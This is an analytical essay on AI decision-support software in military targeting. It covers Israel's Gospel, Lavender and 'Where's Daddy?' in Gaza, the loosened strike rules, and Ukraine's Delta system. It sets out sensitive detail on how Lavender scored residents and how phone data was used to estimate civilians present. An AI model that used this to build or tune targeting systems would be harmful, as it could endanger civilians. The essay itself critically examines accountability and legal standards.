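Most public knowledge of the software that followed comes from three press investigations. The Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine published two of them with the Hebrew site Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, from November 2023, draws on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on six intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The third is Dwoskin's (2024) Washington Post article *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, which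 draws on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. Most of these sources are anonymous, since describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel. Many had first-hand knowledge, but some may have had grievances against former superiors or wanted to shift blame for what they had taken part in.

### Running out of targets

Israel attacked roughly 100 to 190 targets a day in its four large campaigns in Gaza between 2008 and 2021, based on totals that +972 Magazine collected. Intelligence sources told the magazine that the air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, gave a similar account in Arab News' *How Israel’s use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare*, and said the military responded by building a database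 of tens of thousands of targets for the next war.

An air force that has hit everything on its list can stop, strike the same places again, accept weaker targets or look for more. The IDF chose to look for more, and there is a reasonable case for doing that in peacetime, when analysts have time to be careful. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had long kept a bank of targets prepared this way. Dwoskin reports that its analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources and keep the entry up to date, and that a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it. These rules made the bank slow to fill.

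According to +972, the IDF created a targeting directorate of hundreds of officers and soldiers in 2019 to speed up target production with AI. In a June 2023 interview quoted by The Jewish Press (2024), Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, dated its founding to about a year later. He also gave the figures that most accounts repeat, saying that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas the new "machine" produced 100 in a day during the 2021 campaign.

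Kochavi was comparing a poor year in peacetime with a war, when rocket launches, phone calls and movements reveal far more. His figure is also hard to reconcile with one from a Unit 8200 commander, who said in a talk at Tel Aviv University that data science had helped the IDF hit 450 targets in the 11-day war of 2021. That is 30% of the 1,500 targets the IDF attacked, but a machine producing 100 a day would have generated 1,100. Either the air force did not attack most of the machine's targets, or the machine produced 100 only on good days. Neither man said how many targets the software had identified correctly.

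One member of the directorate told +972 Magazine that staff worked from a checklist with no time to look deeply into a target, and that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Like General Kurilla's efficiency measure for the XVIII Airborne Corps, this standard rewarded speed, and analysts gained nothing by dropping a doubtful target.

Commanders and politicians had their own reasons to like large numbers of targets. Israeli officials called the 2021 fighting the first "artificial intelligence war", according to Defense News' *Israel pushes military digital transformation in the age of ‘artificial intelligence war’*. Sylvia (2025) dates the first combat use of Fire Factory, a program for planning air strikes quickly, to the same campaign. Israel toppled nine high-rises that year. A security source told +972 that the aim was partly to put pressure on Hamas and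 partly to give the Israeli public a "victory image". The newspaper Haaretz later revealed that soldiers had used fake social media accounts to spread clips of the strikes among Israelis.

### How the three programs work

The Gospel, *Habsora* in Hebrew, draws on a database called "the pool", which Unit 8200 and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, developed after intelligence failed to reach soldiers in the 2006 Lebanon war. Hundreds of algorithms search the pool, each for a specific clue. Developers trained one to scan thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for a buried rocket. Others compare pictures of the same farmland taken over years to find tiny changes. The Gospel combines their estimates, and an analyst who queries it gets the coordinates of a suspected tunnel, launcher or building. If the analyst accepts the suggestion,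 a senior officer puts it in the target bank. A former officer told Dwoskin that such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes.

Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) lists the kinds of structure the Gospel reportedly nominates, including military sites and tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", meaning high-rises and public buildings that Israel strikes so that civilians will put pressure on Hamas. Unlike a tunnel, a family home is listed only because of someone who lives there, so the recommendation can be no more reliable than the identification of that person. A source who had worked on earlier campaigns told +972 Magazine that, for power targets, analysts were asked to find high-rises "with half a floor that can be attributed to Hamas". Software that searches millions of records for connections makes such a floor much easier to find, whether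 or not the floor has military value.

According to +972, Lavender gives almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. The best technical description comes from a lecture in early 2023 by the head of Unit 8200's AI and data science centre, introduced as Colonel Yoav. He described a program "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology.

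The method, positive-unlabelled learning, needs labelled examples only of fighters, whereas an ordinary classifier would also need labelled examples of civilians. The developers supply the records of people whom intelligence already considers members of an armed group, along with everyone else's records, which are unlabelled. The program works out what the labelled people have in common that most others lack, and ranks the others by how closely they resemble the labelled people. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", Colonel Yoav said.

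Lavender's scores depend heavily on whom the army counts as a known member. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. A model trained on their phone habits will tend to give high scores to other emergency workers. Because the model looks for people who resemble known members, a fighter who behaves quite differently may also score low. Nobody has labelled the civilians, so the training data cannot show whether a bus driver with a high score is a civilian or an unidentified member. To estimate the error rate, people have to investigate a sample of cases by other means.

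Three people told Dwoskin that being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changing address and phone number, or being named in Hamas files could raise a person's score. The first two factors also appear in a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200 until after the attack. He wrote of "hundreds and thousands" of such features, which people choose at first and the machine later finds automatically. +972's sources said Lavender mistakenly flagged police officers, militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one.

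At least one of these inputs means something different in wartime. In peacetime, someone who keeps moving house may be hiding. By the end of November 2023, according to the United Nations, the war had driven 1.7 million people in Gaza from their homes, and many were losing phones or handing them to relatives. Unless the developers adjusted the model, displacement alone could have raised a family's scores. Nobody has published whether they adjusted it. The Pentagon's continuous monitoring is supposed to catch this kind of drift.

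The third program, "Where's Daddy?", is one of several that track people already marked as targets and alert an officer when they arrive at a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the IDF uses a tool with this function but could not confirm other technical details. Locating a phone from nearby cell towers is imprecise, and someone other than the owner may be carrying it. Even a correct alert is no evidence that the person is a fighter, since a teacher wrongly scored by Lavender would also trigger one by coming home.

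Sources who spoke to Sophia Goodfriend for *Kill Lists*, in the London Review of Books, confirmed the same three tools and much the same role for each.

### What the military confirms, denies and leaves out

In its own account, published that June and last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls claims that the tools select targets autonomously "completely false". In an earlier reply to the Guardian, it denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

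| | What reporters' sources describe | What the military says | Missing from both statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gospel | Recommends buildings and sites from pooled intelligence | It suggests physical objects for analysts to research; first used in an operation in 2021 | Error rate; share of suggestions that analysts reject |
| Lavender | Scores residents from 1 to 100 for likely membership of an armed group | It is a database that cross-references intelligence on operatives, and not a list of people approved for attack | Scores, threshold, training data |
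| "Where's Daddy?" | Signals that a marked person has come home | Nothing | The tool itself |

The denial about prediction conflicts with Colonel Yoav's lecture. They can both be accurate if he was describing a tool other than Lavender that the IDF no longer uses, or if the military does not consider a ranking by likelihood a prediction. Accounts of when Lavender was developed also differ. +972 Magazine reports that the IDF developed it for the current war, while Dwoskin's sources date it to 2020, which fits better with the lecture's account of a first use in May 2021.

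The disagreement over the Gospel is narrower and partly about vocabulary. In November 2023 the IDF said that the system used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". Since 2024 it has said that the system helps an analyst decide where to look. The IDF may have used "targets" in the first statement to mean candidates, since its procedures require an analyst to examine each suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer to approve it, and an operational commander to decide on the strike. The Israeli legal scholars Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, cited in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), likewise call the tools "a very preliminary" part of targeting.

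Even as written, those procedures leave a gap. The IDF requires the analyst to check a suggestion against the sources it came from, but against additional information only "to the extent additional sources are relevant". Rechecking the original sources will show if the software misread an intercepted call, but finding out that the intercept was of the wrong man takes other evidence. The older rule for the target bank was stricter, requiring two independent sources. Several officers told +972 and the Post that practice during the war fell well short of both standards.

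### Engineers, linguists and the dispute inside Unit 8200

Unit 8200 had been experimenting with data science for more than seven years when Sariel took command in February 2021. During a sabbatical at the National Defense University in Washington, he had written *The Human-Machine Team*, published under a pen name. In it he describes a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving new targets, although he leaves the final decision to attack with people. He also predicted that technology could replace 80% of the intelligence analysts who specialise in foreign languages within five years.

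Dwoskin reports that the unit moved in that direction under Sariel and other intelligence leaders. One person told her that by October 2023, 60% of its staff worked in engineering and technical jobs, twice the share of a decade earlier. Part of that change came before Sariel, and the figure doesn't show how many linguists left, since the unit may also have grown. Three people told her that the unit had cut Arabic specialists, removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI, and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. The removals probably mattered more than the staffing ratio, because officers who saw sceptics lose their posts had a reason to keep quiet about their own doubts.

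An internal audit found that some of the software for processing Arabic missed slang and key phrases, and two people said it was less accurate than a human officer. Hamas members often used *batikh*, watermelon, as a code word for a bomb, and the software could not tell those conversations from ones about fruit. Daily reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm. "Everything was treated as the same", one former senior official said. Analysts could click through to the underlying information, but a commander who read two findings that agreed could not tell whether they were independent or came from the same program.

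Two former senior commanders told the Post that the focus on AI was a significant reason Hamas surprised Israel on 7 October. The unit had once let junior analysts bypass their immediate superiors and take warnings to senior commanders, but by 2023, they said, this had become less common. An experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plans for breaking through the border could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time.

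The charge is serious, but the evidence for it is limited. A person had found the plan and understood it, so the software did not hide it. The charge is that the unit had stopped listening to people like her, but commanders can ignore an unwelcome warning for many reasons, including a settled view of what the enemy wants. The two former commanders are anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether they were among those who lost the argument over AI. Sariel resigned over the intelligence failures, but that does not mean he accepted this explanation of them. He and Kochavi declined to comment to the Post.

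A weaker version of the charge is easier to defend, namely that a unit that measures itself by targets per day will tend to put its money and best people into finding targets rather than giving warning. Software that compares satellite pictures is well suited to finding a launcher or a tunnel, but giving warning requires working out what Hamas intends to do, and that may depend on a single document and one person's reading of it.

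The military told the Post it was "off the mark" to claim that its use of AI endangers lives, and said the tools had reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate. It also said an officer must sign off on every recommendation. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, whom Israeli intelligence briefed in 2021, argued that finding enemy capabilities faster shortens a war and so reduces casualties. Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, thinks Western armies need such tools. He told the Post they are a "game-changer" for pace, but he doubts that they have improved the quality of decisions.

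### Checking a machine without linguists

Suppose the software transcribes a call in which a man promises to bring a watermelon at six, translates it and adds it to his score. An Arabic linguist can play the recording, hear market noise and the man haggling over the price, and conclude that he sells fruit. An analyst who knows no Arabic can only reread the translation, which contains any mistake the software made, so her check is no more independent than the Patriot crew's query to the Tornado.

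A unit also needs linguists to find out how often its software makes mistakes. The audit of the Arabic software relied on comparing its output with what a human officer would have concluded. Linguists have to repeat that comparison as slang and code words change. With fewer of them, the unit will find fewer errors, and managers could mistake that for an improvement in the software.

The military still has reason to use the software, since no team of linguists could listen to every call in Gaza. The loss of Arabic skills affects Lavender, which relies on contacts and messages between people, more than the Gospel, which uses satellite images. Spotting fabric over a rocket pit doesn't require Arabic.

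Unit 8200 seems to have accepted part of this view. Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'*, which summarises the Post's findings, reports that the unit has recruited more Arabic speakers since the attack, some of them to evaluate and criticise its AI systems. The unit has also built an Arabic language model for a chatbot that analyses text messages and social media posts, according to New York Times reporting in Ynet's *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages*. The IDF did not respond when the Guardian asked how the unit keeps such models from worsening inaccuracies and biases, according to an extract in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israeli military reservists using expertise gained at Google, Meta and Microsoft*.

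## How Israel's strike rules in Gaza changed the use of AI output

The Israeli military had already used the Gospel in one campaign before October 2023. After the Hamas attack, it kept its software but changed its orders on whom officers could strike, who had to approve a strike and how many civilians a strike could endanger.

The New York Times published the fullest account of those orders in December 2024. Its reporters reviewed dozens of military documents and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped choose, vet or approve strikes. Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims* covers the findings in detail, and Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* summarizes them more briefly. The military confirmed that it had changed its rules but disputed much of the rest in a long reply,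 IDF (2025).

### The order of 7 October

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took more than 250 hostages. At 1 p.m., while gunmen were still inside the country, the high command authorised mid-ranking officers to strike thousands of places in Gaza and to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier campaigns, officers had approved most strikes only after concluding that no civilian would die.

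| Date | Rule, as the New York Times reported it |
|---|---|
| Earlier campaigns | Usually no expected civilian deaths; in some cases up to five, rarely ten or more |
| 7 October 2023, 1 p.m. | Mid-ranking officers may endanger up to 20 civilians per strike |
| 8 October, 10.50 p.m. | All strikes together may endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
| 10 October | No daily limit |
| From November | Half the earlier number of civilians for strikes on low-ranking targets |

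The order also widened the range of people whom officers could strike. According to Reuters, the air force could now bomb rank-and-file militants, for example, at home among relatives and neighbours, where previously it had to catch them alone outdoors. This probably changed how the army used AI more than the 20-civilian limit did. A program that lists thousands of junior members is of little use to an air force that can hardly ever strike them, but once their homes were permissible targets, anyone on the list with a known address could be struck.

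A senior officer told the newspaper that the military believed Israel's existence was at stake. It also feared an invasion from Lebanon by Hezbollah, an Iranian-backed militia. To carry out thousands of strikes in a short time, senior commanders had to delegate authority they normally kept.

The military denies that it gave officers sweeping permission to endanger 20 civilians in every strike. It says its civilian casualty limits only determine which rank must approve a strike, and that every commander must still judge whether the harm would be excessive. It does not say which limits applied in October 2023, so both accounts are consistent with less senior officers being able to approve more expected deaths than before without asking a superior. The accounts differ on whether those officers made a real judgement about each strike under the limit.

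The daily limit of 500 endangered civilians is harder to interpret. Officers could have used it up with 25 strikes that each endangered 20 civilians. The air force announced that it had hit 3,600 targets in its first 100 hours, or about 860 a day. At that rate, the limit would have allowed an average of about 0.6 endangered civilians per target. Military sources told the New York Times that the limit was a precaution meant to hold down the number of strikes, and on these figures it could have done so. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, thought mid-level officers might have read it as a quota of permissible deaths. After 10 October only the limits on single strikes remained, and these did not cap the total.

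Israel's air force dropped nearly 30,000 munitions in the opening weeks, more than in the next eight months combined. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, which shares its title with the New York Times investigation, reports 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. That was almost five times as many as Airwars had recorded in any comparable period anywhere.

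One case allows a rough comparison of the old and new rules. In 2014 the army attacked the house of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior member of the militant group Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It first telephoned the neighbours and dropped a small warning munition on the roof, and everybody got out, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023 it bombed a house he was visiting without any warning, killing him and 20 members of his extended family, among them a two-month-old baby. The aims also differed, since a warning that empties a house lets the target escape. The military points out that the law requires no warning in such a case. Nobody has reported that AI had a part in either strike, which suggests that the rules could change this much without it.

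### When the target bank ran out

Within days, the air force had used up the targets it vetted before the war. Officers now had wide authority to strike but too few prepared targets, and their superiors wanted more. One intelligence officer, quoted by the Guardian and then by SpaceWar, said they were "constantly being pressured" to bring new targets.

The military turned to the Gospel to identify buildings as targets and to Lavender to identify people. Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that Lavender had until then been an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its names by hand and found that about 90% had links to Hamas. The army then let officers treat Lavender's list much like an order. At its height the list held 37,000 names.

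The sequence of events matters to the argument about causes. The order to accept more civilian deaths came first, on the afternoon of the attack. The shortage of targets followed, and then the wide use of Lavender.

In Opinio Juris, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott asked whether anyone could have reviewed targets properly when the air force was hitting about 36 an hour. Tal Mimran, the former Israeli military legal adviser, had said that at most 50 lawyers served the command responsible for Gaza, and Elliott guessed that perhaps ten were on duty for targeting at any time. Each lawyer would then have had about 17 minutes per target, which Elliott thought implausibly little time for a diligent review amid the country's shock and anger.

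A former military lawyer named Cox objected in the comments that armies do not need a lawyer to read every file. In his experience, the best commanders learned the law well enough to bring him only the doubtful ones. He also criticised Elliott for relying on anonymous sources. His first point weakens the calculation, as does the fact that some of the 3,600 targets came from the bank, where a lawyer had already reviewed them. But Cox also said that reading files had let him notice problems others had missed and stop several strikes that would have killed civilians. An army that skips the reading will miss some of these problems, even if the law permits it to skip.

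### What counted as confirmation

One of +972's sources said he spent about 20 seconds on each name Lavender produced, checked dozens a day, and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". Common Dreams, reporting on the same investigation, said the check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the army knew that any woman on the list was a mistake. Fortune (2024) repeated the figures of 37,000 names and 90% accuracy but cautioned that the sources were unnamed and their account unverified.

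If both figures are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Confirming that a target is male removes the women among them but none of the wrongly listed men. The real number of errors may have been higher, because the sample tested for links to Hamas, a looser test than the legal one, and the team that trained Lavender had reportedly counted some civil defence workers as operatives. Elliott also notes the sources' claim that Unit 8200 widened the search during the first weeks. If the unit lowered the acceptance threshold after the sample was taken, the 90% figure no longer applied to the list in use.

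Workload does not easily explain why the officer spent 20 seconds on each name. Sixty names a day at that speed take 20 minutes. He presumably had other duties, such as finding addresses and preparing the strikes, but by his own account the number of names did not force him to decide so fast. More likely, nobody expected him to do more.

The New York Times separately reported, citing three officers, that some units treated a man's listing in Lavender as enough to confirm he was a militant. Other units asked for independent evidence, such as a recorded call in which the man talked about his own role. Nobody has published how many units followed each practice.

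The military says it knows of no case in which a unit relied on a Lavender listing alone, and that doing so would have broken its protocols. It adds that three officers out of more than 100 interviewees are few, that it cannot examine anonymous witnesses, and that those officers may not have known about later checks. The last point is fair, since analysts may never learn that a commander rejected a name they passed on. Still, a later check helps only if the person making it can see how weak the identification was, and the Washington Post found that daily reports did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from an analyst's.

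The IDF states in its published account of its directives, updated in October 2026, that neither the Gospel nor Lavender may be the sole basis for identifying a target, "regardless of how accurate they are". It also forbids strikes on whole categories of people without an assessment of each strike. These rules for AI output are firmer than any in the American or British documents.

The account describes how an analyst must check a suggestion from the Gospel, but for Lavender it only rules out relying on the listing alone and does not specify what other evidence an analyst needs. Read very literally, this would allow an officer to rely on the listing after confirming only that the listed person is a man. The current text also does not establish what the directives required in October 2023, because the military says it revises them as needed.

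The military describes Lavender as regularly updated, with verified data, but six officers told the New York Times that the databases of phone numbers and addresses sometimes held outdated information, which raised the risk of mistaking a civilian for a militant. Both accounts could be true, since even a frequently updated database can contain outdated entries when most of the population is on the move.

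### Counting civilians by their phones

After identifying a target, officers had to estimate how many civilians a strike would endanger. In earlier campaigns, they had usually done this by watching the targeted building. In this war, the New York Times reported, they often relied on a simple statistical model of phone use across a wide area. +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty*, published in June 2025, explains how the model worked, citing two intelligence sources.

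The program uses phone activity to estimate what share of a neighbourhood's residents have left, then applies that share to every house. If 80% appear to have gone, a house where ten people lived before the war counts as holding two. An area is "green" if the program estimates that 20% or fewer of its residents remain.

An error in the evacuation estimate can have as much effect as a change in the casualty limit. At 80% evacuation, a building that housed 100 people before the war is estimated to hold 20, so a mid-ranking officer could approve the strike under the October limit. If half the residents had actually stayed, the strike would endanger 50 people, but the file would list 20.

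The method would be flawed even if the neighbourhood figure were exactly right, because families tend to leave or stay together. Suppose that in a street of ten houses, with ten residents each, eight families have left and two have stayed. The program gets the street's total right but assigns two people to every house, when each holds either ten or none. The army looked for houses to which a suspect had returned, sometimes using the tool that alerted officers to his arrival. A man who sleeps at home has probably not evacuated his family, so in this example the army would be most likely to strike the houses with ten people.

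Counting phones also misses people, because young children do not carry them and a family without electricity may share one or keep it switched off. A calculation that starts from the pre-war residents leaves out displaced people who moved into houses and schools. +972 learned of one school strike in 2025 that killed three times as many civilians as the army had estimated were in the building.

One of the sources said that his whole area of Khan Younis, a city in southern Gaza, was marked green when "it clearly wasn't". In May 2025 a strike there hit the home of a doctor, Alaa al-Najjar, and killed her husband and nine of her ten children. The army said it had aimed at suspects and that residents had evacuated the area. Nobody has shown that the phone estimate led to this strike, but the army's explanation also assumed that residents had left.

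The military calls the criticism partial and flawed. It says it relied on neighbourhood rates only occasionally, that it also used visual surveillance and careful timing when it could, and that its methods have been highly accurate. It accepts that in some phases officers lacked the time or resources for certain measures, but says this broke no law.

The Israeli military has not published accuracy rates for its estimates of how many people a strike would kill. To calculate them, it would have to compare the estimates with the actual deaths, but the New York Times and +972 both report that it seldom or never counted the dead after a strike. The military says its investigative bodies are examining many hundreds of incidents of alleged misconduct. Those investigations can establish what went wrong in a particular house, but they cannot measure the average error in the estimates because they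 cover only incidents that drew complaints.

### Junior and senior targets

Before the war, according to +972's sources, the army reserved deliberate strikes on family homes for a few dozen senior commanders. Officers collected evidence of each man's rank, found out where he lived, and confirmed that he was there, which they could do because the list was short. When the army made junior militants eligible for these strikes, the list grew roughly a thousandfold and the old procedure became very time-consuming. One source said that in war there was no time to build a case against every junior militant, so the army accepted the software's margin of error.

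Senior targets still received closer attention, and the army tolerated far more civilian deaths in strikes on them. +972 reports that the army allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant and hundreds for a senior one. The New York Times found that commanders approved several strikes on Hamas leaders knowing that each could endanger more than 100 civilians. The military says it never approved such a strike solely to kill one commander. It says high-ranking figures were sometimes with other militants at important military sites, which justified putting more civilians at risk.

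Airwars counts at least 126 civilians killed in the strike on the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023, which Israel said killed the battalion commander Ibrahim Biari. Airwars also counts between 12 and 24 fighters killed, so the military could say the strike had more than one target. These figures don't show what officers expected before the strike.

Careful identification reduced the risk of striking the wrong person but did not protect bystanders. The military also reserved its most thorough checks for commanders, where they could save fewer lives overall. In an invented example, 50 strikes on commanders at 100 civilians each would endanger 5,000 people, while 1,000 strikes on junior members at 20 each would endanger 20,000. A force that allocates checks by the target's rank will tend to get this result whenever there are enough junior targets.

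Targets became scarce again after Israel ended a ceasefire in March 2025. +972's two sources said that most of the people the army then targeted had a low rank or none, and that it carried out many strikes without checking that the target was in the building. "There aren't many targets left", one said, adding that staff were looking hard for new ones and finding poor ones.

### Were the rules or the software to blame?

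Some analysts hold the people who wrote the rules responsible, in line with Kahn and colleagues' general warning about procedures that require too much reliance on an algorithm. On this view, Lavender ranked people, and commanders decided that a place in the ranking was enough to target someone.

Others think the software itself changed how the army behaved. *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (Sylvia 2025) argues that the IDF used AI to expand and speed up its targeting and did not try to refine it. Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, whom Elliott quotes, hold that "target expansion, not refinement, is the point and outcome of such systems". In a 2024 essay on the "need" for speed and its harm to civilians, the legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo raised the related concern that speed and volume wear down judgement until a looser standard seems normal.

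The variation between units favours the first view. If the software alone led people to stop checking, every unit that used it should have stopped, and some did not. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from three officers and nobody has compared what the units were doing. A unit with a long queue of urgent targets might have stopped checking because of the volume, which would fit the second view equally well.

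In 2021 the Israeli military already had the Gospel and a program for finding suspected militants, yet the air force ran out of worthwhile targets in ten days. In 2023 it had similar tools and looser strike rules, and the campaign went on for months. By then the software had also improved, and the war aims had grown from weakening Hamas to destroying it. Even so, a better list of junior militants would have made little difference in 2021, because officers could seldom have struck the people on it under the rules at the time.

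The timing of the order supports the same conclusion. Commanders had already raised the number of civilian deaths they would accept when the target bank ran out and Lavender's list came into general use. Officers told the New York Times that the reasons were the scale of the attack and the fear of a second front. Several also described a vengeful mood, and about a dozen sources said that some officers had become much less strict about following protocol.

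The empty target bank is the best evidence that the AI itself shaped the campaign. An order permitting strikes on thousands of junior militants has little effect if nobody knows who they are. Lavender supplied the names. Without it, officers would have had to hit the same places again, find targets much more slowly, or bomb with less pretence of selection. They would not necessarily have stopped, since the air force was also striking buildings and political leaders had promised to dismantle Hamas. But striking the homes of so many low-ranking men in the war's first months required a long list of them.

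The software may also have directly loosened one rule, the requirement for an independent check. The army approved the wide use of Lavender after the sample showed 90% accuracy, and a headquarters could cite that figure to justify dropping the check. No such figure exists for a human analyst's habits. Dorsey and Bo's worry seems justified here, because a measured accuracy that looked high made a weaker procedure easier to defend.

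The number of names may not have made the quick check unavoidable. At half an hour per name, 100 analysts working ten hours a day could have reviewed all 37,000 in under three weeks. That is 2,000 names a day, more than twice the number of targets the air force was hitting at its fastest. The army could also have checked only the people it was about to strike. But half an hour is an assumption, and building a proper case might take days and need an Arabic linguist, of whom there were too few. The army probably lacked skilled staff more than time, and it had chosen its staffing before the war.

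On the whole, the human rules explain more of the harm than misidentified targets do. If 100 strikes on listed men each killed the full allowance of 20 civilians, and one name in ten was wrong, they would kill 2,000 bystanders and ten wrongly identified men. Removing the ten mistaken strikes would save 210 people. Halving the allowance, as the military did for low-ranking targets that November, would save 1,000. The allowance was a maximum and most strikes presumably fell below it, but it would still matter more than the error rate at most plausible values. Sylvia accepts much of this, writing that a military's operating procedures ultimately determine the impact of its AI systems.

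The November change is an imperfect test of how the rules affected the use of AI output, because the military tightened its protocols and dropped fewer bombs at the same time, partly to conserve munitions, and the rules remained far looser than before the war. The military has not released records of how many names each unit rejected before and after the change, or Lavender's threshold on each date, both of which would help.

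### What a reasonable commander may take from a score

The legality of an attack under international law depends on what the commander knew or should have known when he decided on it. In its 2003 judgment on General Stanislav Galić, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said the test for proportionality was whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers call this the reasonable commander standard and apply a similar test to whether a target was military. The IDF relies on this standard when it says that its officers should be judged by the estimate made before a strike, not by the results.

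The standard allows a commander to rely on software, and he may be wrong without breaking the law, just as he may when an informer misleads him. But "reasonable use" requires him to know roughly what the score means. If he knows that about one name in ten is mistaken, he can foresee such errors before he strikes. Additional Protocol I also directs attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. It gives no percentage, and states disagree on how much doubt triggers the rule, so lawyers could argue over whether 90% accuracy is enough on its own.

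There is less room for disagreement when other evidence was available, because the duty is to do everything feasible to verify the target. A score that might suffice for a fleeting target in open country would not suffice for a man asleep at home if an analyst could have listened to his calls that afternoon. The phone-based estimate raises the same issue. Bo told +972 that using imprecise statistics to predict civilian harm could violate the duty of precaution. The military replies that it uses whatever is reasonably available and that no method is perfect in a war of this intensity. That answer is good if officers had nothing better than the neighbourhood rate, but poor if they knew, as the two sources claim, that families were still living in houses marked as nearly empty.

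The standard is also hard to apply to a list of targets. A court looks at one attack at a time, and each strike on a name with a 90% chance of being correct may look defensible. Whoever authorises 37,000 such names can expect thousands of mistakes, but a court reviewing a single strike would not be judging that decision. The protocol partly addresses this because its duty to verify targets binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a headquarters that sets the length of the check is arguably planning the attacks that follow. Prosecutors would need the internal orders to make that case. The military says it investigates irregular incidents in which someone may have broken its procedures, which would not include a strike on a wrong name that had passed every check the unit required.

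## Decision-support software in Ukraine's defensive war

Ukraine's armed forces use targeting software mainly to find Russian soldiers, vehicles and drones near a front line. Unlike the people Lavender scored in Gaza, a man in uniform between two armies is almost certainly a fighter, so Ukrainian officers mostly need to know where he is and which crew can reach him before he hides.

Ukraine's best-known decision-support programs are Delta, a shared digital map of the battlefield; Kropyva, a tablet map that artillery crews also use to calculate their aim; and GIS Arta, which passes targets to guns. Ukrainian programmers, many of them volunteers, began developing them after fighting broke out in the east of the country in 2014. Most of the programs' functions don't use AI.

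### From a sighting to a strike

In an underground command post on the eastern front, software draws frames on live drone video: green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces and orange where the two are hard to tell apart. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), reported from the post for the New York Times, describes a red frame appearing around a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates, and a marker appeared on the Delta map for every nearby unit to see. Three attack drones were in the air within minutes. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units.

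AI was used only for detection, the first step in this sequence. The other steps were mapping, sharing, and decisions by the officer and the drone crews. Delta also takes in satellite images, radio intercepts and sightings that civilians report through a chatbot tied to a government app.

Kropyva helps artillery crews calculate how to aim at a position on the map. GIS Arta takes a target's coordinates and offers the target to artillery units that can hit it, which led reporters in 2022 to compare it to a ride-hailing app. It is unclear how widely crews still use GIS Arta, because later reporting concentrates on Delta.

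| Step | Program | Does it use AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Marking possible targets in video | Avengers, inside Delta | Yes |
| Putting a target on the shared map | Delta | No, a person enters it |
| Scheduling drone flights so that they don't jam or duplicate each other | Mission Control, inside Delta | No |
| Calculating a gun's aim | Kropyva | No |
| Offering a target to a suitable gun | GIS Arta | No, it matches by rules such as range |
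| Answering commanders' questions | SPECTR, a chatbot linked to Delta | Yes; commanders were about to start testing it in August 2026 |

A battalion chief of staff told Méheut and Konovalova that artillery once needed at least 20 minutes to fire its first rounds after a unit reported a position, and now needs three to five. Most of that gain probably comes from ordinary software rather than AI, since the old delay was largely due to a chain of radio calls.

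### How far Delta has spread

Before 2022, much of the Ukrainian army resisted Delta and preferred paper maps and radios. In 2023 the Ministry of Defence took over Delta from Aerorozvidka, the volunteer group that created it. In August 2025, according to the defence publisher Janes, the defence minister signed a decree introducing it at every level of the armed forces and said it would become the only source for all their data exchange. In early 2026 Delta's Mission Control module replaced drone units' paper reports.

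Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* that units logged just over 200,000 confirmed hits in June 2026, almost twice the January figure. The total includes enemy drones shot down as well as people, vehicles and shelters. Part of the growth may reflect wider counting, because the ministry kept adding types of mission to its reward scheme during those months.

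Avengers, an AI object-detection program, was finding about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in September 2024. Delta now carries more than 75,000 video streams a day. The ministry said in October 2025 that the AI took 2.2 seconds on average to detect equipment and was 70% accurate, according to Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025). In August 2026, Britain signed an agreement for access to the Avengers database to train its own models. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Britain may also use the data for decision support.

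### Why a detection carries limited weight

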